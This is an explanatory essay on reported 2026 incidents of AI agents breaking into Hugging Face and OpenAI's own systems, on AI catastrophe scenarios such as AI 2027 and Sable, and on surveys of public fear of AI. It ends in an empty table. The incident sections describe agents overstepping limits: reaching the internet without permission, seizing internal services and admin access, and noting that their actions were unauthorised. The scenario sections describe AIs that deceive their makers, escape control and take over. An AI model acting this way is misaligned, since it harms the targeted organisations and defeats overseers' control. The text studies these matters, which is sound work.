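Fast Company Middle East preferred Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". Its writer thought an AI that appears devilishly clever might be too crude to know better, like Mickey Mouse's persistent and oblivious brooms. He doubted only the happy ending, because neither the heads of the AI companies nor government officials seemed likely to step in as the sorcerer does. The agents at OpenAI were persistent like the brooms, but they were not oblivious, since many of them wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds.

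Headlines, however, often described the models as going rogue. The Irish Times' *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026) was typical, and Scientific American covered AISI's findings under the headline *AI agents went rogue again*. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* had a more neutral title but called OpenAI's systems "rogue models" in the text. Virtualization Review (2026) said in its headline that Claude "goes rogue", but its article reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of a deliberate escape or an independent objective.

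Some writers have objected to the word "rogue." In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is good for clickbait but likely to hide more important issues. Ahmed (2026), an editor at Fortune, describes "going rogue" as a way of explaining the failings of models that lacked proper limits. The word implies that the software has a will of its own, and readers who blame the software may not ask what the company did.

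There was plenty to ask about. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack to be highly persistent, and ran the tests with reduced safeguards. Its own report also describes a series of missed chances:

- In May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission during training.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to another message board and a test that was probing OpenAI's internal network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.
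- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They took it offline and fixed the weakness they had found.
- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. The people in charge of responding to incidents did not yet appreciate the significance of the message boards.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. Moody also describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki in the spring and made edits under a name that imitated its administrator's. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

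The critics have a point about the word "rogue". It doesn't have to imply a will, since people also talk about rogue waves, but most readers who see it next to "AI" in a headline will probably think of Skynet. Blaming everything on the set-up would be just as misleading. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44. Some of those models may simply have been less capable, but the same challenge clearly didn't produce the same behaviour in all of them. AISI also found that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. How a company trains its model is also a human decision, and "misconfigured test" and "rogue AI" obscure that decision about equally.

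### Hype or warning?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that people shouldn't treat every such incident as evidence of rogue AI. He sees a real problem in systems that achieve their goals in ways nobody intended, but he thinks this is still far from the science-fiction scenario in which AI rapidly becomes so intelligent that people lose control of it. He also distrusts the companies' accounts, because a frightening story about a model also advertises how capable it is. "This is the sales pitch", he said. He thinks such hype can attract investors and encourage regulation that puts the largest companies at the centre of oversight.

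Schneier disagreed about the hype. He thought the idea of a marketing gimmick became much harder to believe once AISI and others had seen similar behaviour. "It went from, oh, that's interesting, to it's happening everywhere", he said. He acknowledged that people had suspected a gimmick at first, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, also records that suspicion.

Schneier's argument is stronger. Hugging Face went to the police before anyone knew OpenAI was involved, and OpenAI's report contains much that a marketing department would not want to publish. AISI is a government body with no model to sell. But "everywhere" is an exaggeration. Meta also disclosed a break-in during a test, but Irregular ran both that test and Anthropic's, so the two companies' incidents may share some causes.

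Thickstun's main point still holds, because a real incident can be very different from the science-fiction scenario. Schneier himself told Anadolu that the agents "are not trying to be malicious" and were acting on the understanding they had. He thinks they do the wrong thing because they misread the context. Misreading may explain the Pilates booking, but it is a less convincing explanation for agents that wrote down that they had no authority to attack Hugging Face.

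### Have people already lost control?

Stuart Russell thinks the losses of control have begun. According to the Hindustan Times, he asked at a conference in November 2026 how people could keep power forever over machines far more powerful than themselves. He said OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and then "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well". He warned that something similar could happen in financial markets.

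Russell's account treats separate events as one. OpenAI says that the activity in its own systems was not part of the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Some of it happened on the same days as the attack, but the most serious activity took place on 19 July, after the attack was over. In one test run that day, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Agents that day gained full control of a cluster of research computers, which OpenAI then had to rebuild. This is alarming, but OpenAI's products and customer data were unaffected, so Russell's phrase "a large part of OpenAI" is too strong. Russell also said that the agents had gone to steal information to do well in their exam, but did not mention the scorer.

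According to the newspaper, a United Nations scientific panel that September defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents in July. Whether it could have stopped them is less clear, because it didn't know the attack was happening. This is close to Wiener's worry that people with an off switch might not know when to use it. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it shut down the tests within about a day, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the model mainly responsible.

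The incidents are good evidence that capable models will sometimes seek access they shouldn't have, even when they can identify it as not allowed. The incidents also weaken Pinker's argument that people would test a powerful AI before giving it control, because testing a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous if the environment isn't secure. Most of the incidents, though not the Pilates booking, happened during tests or training.

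These incidents are weak evidence of how often this happens. Virtualization Review reports that Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of those reviewed, while AISI's figure is about one in 12. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and a hard task, so neither figure applies to a chatbot in an office. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products.

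Counts of incidents have a different weakness, since they can rise when people look harder for incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation, recorded 11.3 reported losses of control a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. This period includes the weeks when newspapers were paying most attention, which may explain some of the increase.

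Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how their behaviour arose in training. The incidents also leave the most frightening part of the technical argument largely untested. None of these agents is known to have had a long-term goal that people would have needed to remove. Some of the agents at Hugging Face noticed that they had lost access and decided to wait, and one told the others that the route no longer worked. But nobody at OpenAI ordered them to stop during the attack, so we don't know whether they would have obeyed.

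## Why do researchers write catastrophe scenarios, and how far can one be trusted?

No AI system has yet taken lasting power from people, so anyone who wants to explain how one could has to imagine it. Several researchers have written scenarios, which are stories that follow one possible course of events from the present day to a catastrophe. They want readers to believe these stories, at least in outline.

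### Three routes to disaster

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) because he thought the usual picture, in which a malicious AI suddenly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong. In the first half of his story, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure. Reported crime is easier to measure than crime, so automated police forces reduce the number of reports, partly by suppressing complaints. Companies raise their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. For a while people notice these problems and choose better targets, but eventually choosing targets becomes too complicated and they hand that to AI too.

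In the second half, some AI systems have begun to seek influence. Training doesn't remove them, because doing well in training helps them gain influence. They stay useful for years, until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover. Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce such systems.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary American company called OpenBrain from 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, the blogger who replied to Ted Chiang, rewrote the group's material to make it more fun to read. OpenBrain uses its AI models to speed up research on better ones. It is racing American and Chinese rivals, and the race with China intensifies when China steals one of its models. OpenBrain trains its models to follow a written list of principles,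 but can't tell whether they are honest or have only learned to seem honest when somebody can check. Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, turns out to be working against the company while pretending to comply.

The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. By 2029 people are obsolete and live in luxury on a basic income, and they trust the AI more each week that it does them no harm. In mid-2030 the AI finds people in the way of its factories and solar panels, and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. *Our first project*, an introduction by AI Futures Project, the small non-profit that produced the scenario, calls the result "utopia (sort of)".

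In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable. Its developer, Galvanic, sets it to work overnight on famous unsolved maths problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Minsky had used in his example. Sable's training has given it strange preferences that nobody chose, and it pursues these instead of turning the Earth into computers to find a proof. It sees that it can satisfy them only by escaping the company's control. It copies itself to other computers, steals money, gets people to work for it, and releases a virus that causes cancer. People then give AI more and more computing power in the hope of a cure.

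OpenBrain asks for a helpful and honest assistant, and Galvanic asks for proofs, but both get an AI whose training has left it with other goals. This makes the two stories much closer to the squiggle version of the paperclip maximiser than to "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", where a person's order causes the disaster. The first half of Christiano's story has more in common with the older tales, because people do choose the flawed targets. But they choose thousands of them, mostly sensible ones, and no single choice causes the disaster.

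The authors also have different purposes. Christiano wanted to give a more realistic picture of the problem. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project say they aim for predictive accuracy and hope that what they describe doesn't happen. But *AI 2040*, which the same group published in 2026, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence by ten years, and the group calls it a recommendation. Yudkowsky and Soares want to persuade readers to support an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and they don't present the details of Sable's escape as a prediction.

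### What a scenario is good for

People can easily hold a vague view of the future without noticing that parts of it don't fit together. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, repeatedly asking what would happen next, then scrapped it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments, and got comments from more than 100 people. They compare this to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which can be useful even though no war will go exactly as the players imagine.

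Readers can also look for hidden assumptions. A commenter on *AI 2040* noticed that it seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will see AI as the AI safety community does, as a race to superintelligence bound up with relations with China. The commenter thought this was far from how politicians think, and asked why the government didn't simply take over the AI companies. These objections would be much harder to raise against the bare claim that governments ought to cooperate.

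A specific story also gives specialists something to check. The Associated Press guide to doomsday scenarios, carried by ABC News, cites a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, on several ways AI might cause human extinction. RAND's researchers concluded that AI could not currently cause nuclear weapons to be used, because of the safeguards in command systems, but that this could change if militaries make AI part of the decision to launch.

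The guide also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, who dismisses the arguments for such disasters as "sci-fi". A general warning is easy to dismiss this way. *AI 2027* lays out specific steps, so anyone who calls it sci-fi can fairly be asked which step is impossible, and the answer would probably be more informative than the label.

The two endings of *AI 2027* don't deserve equal trust as forecasts, because a writer who knows where a story has to end will tend to choose the events that lead there. *AI 2027* says the race ending was written without aiming at any particular outcome. It says the slowdown ending was written next, to show how things could go better, and was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

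One way to reduce this problem is to write many scenarios at once. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, builds five scenarios from two uncertainties: whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings. Readers are less likely to mistake one of ten endings for a prediction, but they are probably also less likely to remember it.

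### How has *AI 2027* held up?

*AI 2027* contains numbers and dates, so people can compare it with what happened. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a self-assessment from early 2026, does this for 2025. For each numerical prediction, it estimates how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
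| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they judged that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that rate, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power to slow, so they moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

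The figure of 65 per cent depends partly on the authors' choice to average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent, but nearly half of those are about computing power, which the authors consider less important. They also found that METR's time horizons had grown slightly faster than one version of their model predicted, but at only two-thirds of the pace shown on the graph they originally published, which contained an error. They reported all of this openly, but they were assessing their own predictions.

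Their expectations have changed more than once since. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A median is the date by which he thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The year in the title *AI 2027* was instead the authors' single most likely year. Their medians were already somewhat later when they published the scenario, and they added a note saying so in November 2025.

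Outsiders disagree about whether such forecasts overestimate the speed of AI progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, on real research tasks inside OpenAI, the length of task AI could complete grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* implies. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts over 18 months and found that most people had underestimated the speed of progress. Both could be right, because *AI 2027* predicted much faster progress than most forecasters did.

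The more serious limitation is that 2025 was the undramatic part of the story. A reader who commented on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that predictions about revenue and test scores can be graded strictly, but nobody can yet grade the claims about alignment. The scenario could be exactly right about revenue and still wrong about Agent-4 turning against its makers. Its good record so far therefore supports its timetable much more than its ending.

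Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, published in 2021, correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says that the 2021 scenario could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the following years. This is impressive, but there is also a selection effect, because Kokotajlo would have been less likely to find an audience for another scenario if the first had been badly wrong.

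### Ten likely details

Yudkowsky warned against learning from stories long before he wrote about Sable. In a 2007 essay on "generalization from fictional evidence", he complained that people bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in discussions of AI as though the films were historical cases. He argued that people start from the film and adjust, so they never consider possibilities that are nothing like it, even though few of them think it is a prophecy. He also pointed out that a storyteller has to fill in details where an honest forecaster would admit to not knowing.

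Those details can make a story seem more likely when they should make it seem less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked some participants how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The average estimate was about 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. But the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because relations are suspended in every future where both happen. The suspension was easier to imagine when the invasion supplied a reason for it. The participants made this mistake even though they were professional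 forecasters and planners.

A scenario has many more than two parts. Suppose that one has ten details, and each is 80 per cent likely if all those before it have come true. The probability of the whole story is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

or about 11 per cent, even though a reader who considered each step in turn would find all of them likely. The result depends heavily on the numbers:

| Probability of each detail | 5 details | 10 details | 20 details |
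|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

For a story with ten details to be more likely than not, each would need a probability of over 93 per cent. *AI 2027* has hundreds of details, so the chance that all of them come true is practically zero. It describes itself as one of many possible futures.

But most of these details don't matter to the outcome. If China never steals a model from OpenBrain, Agent-4 could still deceive its makers. If four of the ten details in the example are enough to cause the disaster, its probability is at least $0.8^4$, or about 41 per cent, assuming that each of the four is still 80 per cent likely when the other six are left out. Readers can therefore cross out every detail that could be different without changing the ending, then judge what is left. Carlsmith's estimates are similar in that they rest on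 six premises rather than a detailed story.

Defenders of scenarios also reply that the general case for AI risk doesn't depend on any one path to catastrophe. Christiano accepted in 2019 that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", but thought that things would probably go badly if training regularly produced influence-seeking systems that people couldn't remove. Yudkowsky often uses chess as an example. A beginner can predict that a grandmaster will beat them, but not which moves the grandmaster will make, because anyone who could predict those would be a grandmaster too.

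The arithmetic supports this reply up to a point. Five paths to disaster, no two of which can happen together, would have a combined probability of 55 per cent if each had a probability of 11 per cent. But this works only if the paths don't share a requirement that is itself unlikely. If all of them require training to give an AI a dangerous goal, and that has a probability of 10 per cent, their combined probability can't exceed 10 per cent, however many paths people think of. The chess comparison has the same weakness, because it assumes a grandmaster who wants to win, and critics such as Thorstad doubt that an AI would be such an opponent.

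### Catastrophe without a villain

Some researchers think the dramatic plots draw attention to the wrong kind of disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, that need disappears, and so does much of people's influence.

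Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how this might happen. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their part in decisions. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch. In politics, AI runs an efficient state in which citizens have no real say. None of this requires an AI to have a secret goal, so this argument doesn't depend on some of the most disputed premises of the technical one.

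The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. In her scenario, these harms gradually weaken society until it can't withstand a further shock and collapses. Kulveit and his colleagues describe a quieter outcome, in which the economy and the state could go on working very well, but for purposes other than people's.

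These arguments have few details, so the conjunction fallacy is less of a problem for them, but Jedlička thinks they leave out too much. He says both accounts treat society as passive and include feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that could slow this down. People have resisted technologies that threatened their livelihoods. For example, English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects political conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has harmed, with different results in the United States, Europe and China. He also thinks the expectation of superintelligence could change society before any exists, perhaps enough to prevent it.

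This is a fair criticism of any account in which the whole world goes the same way without resistance. But resistance might not succeed. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and his colleagues expect that to change. The screenwriters had bargaining power in 2023 because the studios couldn't make films without them. People may therefore have the most influence over this process early on, when they have the least reason to be alarmed. Jedlička also lists mechanisms that could change the outcome without estimating how likely any of them is to do so.

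A risk without a villain or a decisive moment is harder to act on. A company that discovers it has built Agent-4 can shut it down, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending. If the trouble comes from thousands of reasonable decisions to let AI do a job better, there is no single machine to shut down. Christiano thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees doing work that people have delegated to them. Eventually nobody could reverse the arrangement, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, most of them AIs, would oppose it.

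It is also harder to say whether such an outcome is bad. Being killed by a biological weapon is obviously bad, but in the first half of Christiano's story people really do get richer for a while, and he allows that there could be legitimate arguments about whether the AI systems' purposes are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Gradual accounts are also harder to test. They rarely give dates, so it would be hard to write a report on them like the one on the first year of *AI 2027*.

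Which kind of disaster is more likely may depend on the speed of progress. Christiano wrote in 2019 that if AI improved fast enough, he would expect something more like the stereotype he was criticising. By November 2026 he thought AI might improve that fast. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports that Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. In lectures introduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he described how a takeover might go and put the chance of one at about even if people built AI as fast as they could. He argued that the attack on Hugging Face had gone much as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely. Those are large exceptions, and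 his estimates are one expert's judgement.

The two kinds of disaster can also happen in sequence. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people have no jobs that matter and the AI has captured their political institutions well before it attacks them with biological weapons. They know by then that they would lose a fight. The slowdown ending avoids the attack because somebody acts years earlier, while a company can still switch off its own model.

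## Do these stories make the public afraid of AI?

People who write catastrophe scenarios hope readers will take the danger more seriously, while critics of Hollywood complain that its robots have made the public afraid of the wrong things. Both assume that stories change what people think about AI. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) explains that researchers disagree about this. Some think that frightening science fiction has a strong and direct effect on the public. Others agree with Kitzinger, who studied British attitudes to biotechnology and found that most people did not take films as a simple guide to what would happen.

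The two sides are partly talking about different effects. A story could change what people can imagine, what they expect, how much they worry, or which policies they support. Someone might be able to describe a war with robots in detail, think it will never happen, and still want strict laws on AI because of job losses.

### What people can imagine

Lilla Vicsek and Robert Pinter, of Corvinus University of Budapest, interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in the city. None of the students was taking a scientific or technical degree or working in IT. Thirty were interviewed between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future involving AI and robots, without considering how likely either was. They asked separately what the student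 expected to happen.

More than half of the students said that the bad future was easier to talk about than the good one. They described uprisings, machine dictatorships and a world that no longer needed people. About a third sometimes just named a film, as in "Like the Matrix!", and assumed that the interviewer would know what they meant. Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague, with better healthcare and robots that cooked and cleaned, and few students could think of a film to help. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

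The good futures were also much less ambitious, and were often close to the present, with more convenient household appliances. In the bad ones, civilisation collapsed or machines reorganised society, usually 100 to 200 years from now.

People can pick up the plots of science fiction without watching it. Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked science fiction, but 50 mentioned it without being prompted. Eight said it had not influenced their views, but seven of them had brought it up anyway. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

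The interviews are good evidence that students use films to talk about AI, but weaker evidence that films caused the imagination gap. All the students had grown up with the same films, so they couldn't be compared with people who hadn't. Good futures may be harder to describe whatever the subject, and naming a film may just be quicker than explaining an idea. Asking the same students about a technology that rarely appears in films would help separate these explanations. Vicsek and Pinter also warn that 60 students from one city can't represent the public.

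An experiment can give better evidence of cause and effect. The psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and others a film without one. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterwards. Films can therefore help people form an idea of a technology, though not necessarily a frightening one.

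### What people expect

Few of the Hungarian students thought films predicted the future. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Most of the others thought it exaggerated something real, and one said such films have "a little bit of truth in them" but are "terribly amplified". A few had reacted against the gloom and become more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. They also point out that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like the plot of a film. If so, a famous story could make a warning less convincing.

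Students in the second group relied less on films, because many of them had used ChatGPT or similar programs. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought fluent chatbots made the old films seem less far-fetched, while others thought using a chatbot showed how exaggerated the films were.

In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, using quotas for age, education and gender. Asked what AI can do, 228 people chose "take over the world" and 624 chose "replace human jobs". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world.

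The researchers did find differences between people who thought entertainment shows AI realistically and people who thought it doesn't. The percentages below come from their published counts.

| Belief | Among people who think portrayals are realistic | Among people who think they are not |
|---|---|---|
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
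| Optimistic about the future of AI (leaving out neutral answers) | 83% | 64% |

The difference in the first row is small. Nader and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but on these counts alone, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Their test may have also included people who were undecided about how realistic the portrayals are.

In the last row, the people who trusted the portrayals were more optimistic, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that believing films makes people afraid. They may have been thinking of different films. When asked what images of AI came to mind, respondents chose helpful robots even more often than killer robots.

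These differences don't show what caused what. Someone who already thinks an AI could take over the world will probably find *The Terminator* more realistic for that reason. People may also be poor at remembering where they got an idea, which could explain why the seven Hungarian students denied any influence from science fiction and then mentioned it.

The British survey by Cave and colleagues provides another comparison. In their 2019 paper, they reported asking 1,078 people whether they had heard each of Cave and Dihal's eight narratives, whether it concerned or excited them, and whether it was likely to come true. These are the results for the four fears:

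| Fear | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 12% |

People thought the better-known fears were more likely to come true. Hearing a story often may make it more believable, or people may hear more about things that really are likely. Concern followed a different pattern. In the alienation narrative, people come to prefer AI's company to each other's. Far fewer people had heard this story than had heard about computers becoming more powerful than humans, but slightly more were concerned about alienation.

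An idea can evidently worry people as soon as they read it in a questionnaire, even if no film has prepared them for it. The comparison between obsolescence and alienation is less reliable because, as the researchers admit, their wording of the two overlapped. When they asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 answers mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

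Critics of catastrophe stories often say that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* held this view. One said that Bostrom's "wonderful stories" make catastrophic risks easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean they are the greatest risks. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such stories distract individual readers.

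Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and allowed each person to take part only once. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

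In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and introductions to read like the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question, which they call "capability", mixed up how probable an outcome was with how serious it would be. In the second, they asked instead how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions.

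The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, some results will look significant by chance. The last column shows which results remained significant at the usual 5 per cent level after the researchers corrected for this.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
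|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
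| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as if 28 in every 100 readers had moved up one point and the rest had not moved.

If the headlines had distracted people, ratings of the immediate risks should have fallen. The only drop was in the second experiment, where people thought immediate harms would have less impact. But they also rated those harms as somewhat more likely, and neither change reappeared in the larger third experiment. Every group rated immediate risks above existential ones, both in how likely they were and in how capable AI was of causing them.

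This is the best evidence available on the distraction claim, and it counts against a simple version of that claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the evidence leaves open whether extinction warnings distract governments and funders, who have limited time and money. Unlike a reader, who can easily worry about two things at once, a regulator may have to choose which one to work on.

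The experiments also can't measure the effect of a lifetime of films. Participants read only five headlines, and many had probably already read dozens like them, so the measured effect could be much smaller than the total effect of such stories. The measured effect could also fade within a day. And headlines lack characters and plot, which are supposed to make stories persuasive.

A longer event seems to have had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 per cent before the event to 70 per cent afterwards. People who knew least about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates most. But the audience was unusual, as its first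 estimate shows, and there was no comparison group. People may also be more likely to give a speaker's answer when they have just heard it.

Other experiments have found smaller effects. In a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev tested different ways of presenting AI, including as a Pandora's box, and found that they had almost no effect on people's opinions of it. Participants still mentioned killer robots and threatening computers when writing in their own words. Like the Hungarian students, they could have these images in mind without basing their opinions on them.

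### Do frightened people support different policies?

The best-known experiment on films and policy concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making each decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting fears from science fiction. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published a test of this accusation in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority.

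Carpenter and Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several featuring killer robots. Half the sample answered this before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that science fiction would be on their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots".

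Neither the name nor the order of the questions made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but asking about films first strengthened opposition only among the keenest viewers. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or military reasons. Carpenter and Young concluded that the weapons themselves worried people more than the campaigners' language did.

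People who watch a lot of science fiction may oppose the weapons for reasons unrelated to the films, since they may also differ from other people in age, politics or interest in technology. The effect of question order is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order. But it appeared in one small part of the sample, and their summary doesn't give the size of the effect. The result suggests that a reminder of science fiction affects people who already know a lot of it.

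An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that support for a ban did not depend on whether she used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". But according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, experiments in the United States suggest that support for using autonomous weapons depends on the context. Many of those experiments described attacks on terrorists, which may have raised approval.

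Even people who accept a warning may not do anything about it. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and can't easily connect human extinction with their own lives.

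The think tank wrote the paper with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State to advise people who want tougher rules on AI, so it wasn't trying to play down the danger. But a survey of how people react to messages can't show which messages would get them to go to a meeting or change their vote.

The finding fits the results from Zurich. A story about a lost job might therefore do more than one about paperclips to make the public demand new laws, even if those laws are meant to prevent a catastrophe.

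### What Americans told pollsters in the autumn of 2026

Several organisations polled Americans about AI in September and October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and while people from AI companies were warning publicly about extinction. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,064 adults by the news organisation Politico and the research firm Public First. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers another survey, by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos. Quinnipiac University, in Connecticut, published a third as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

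| Answer | Share of Americans | Poll |
|---|---|---|
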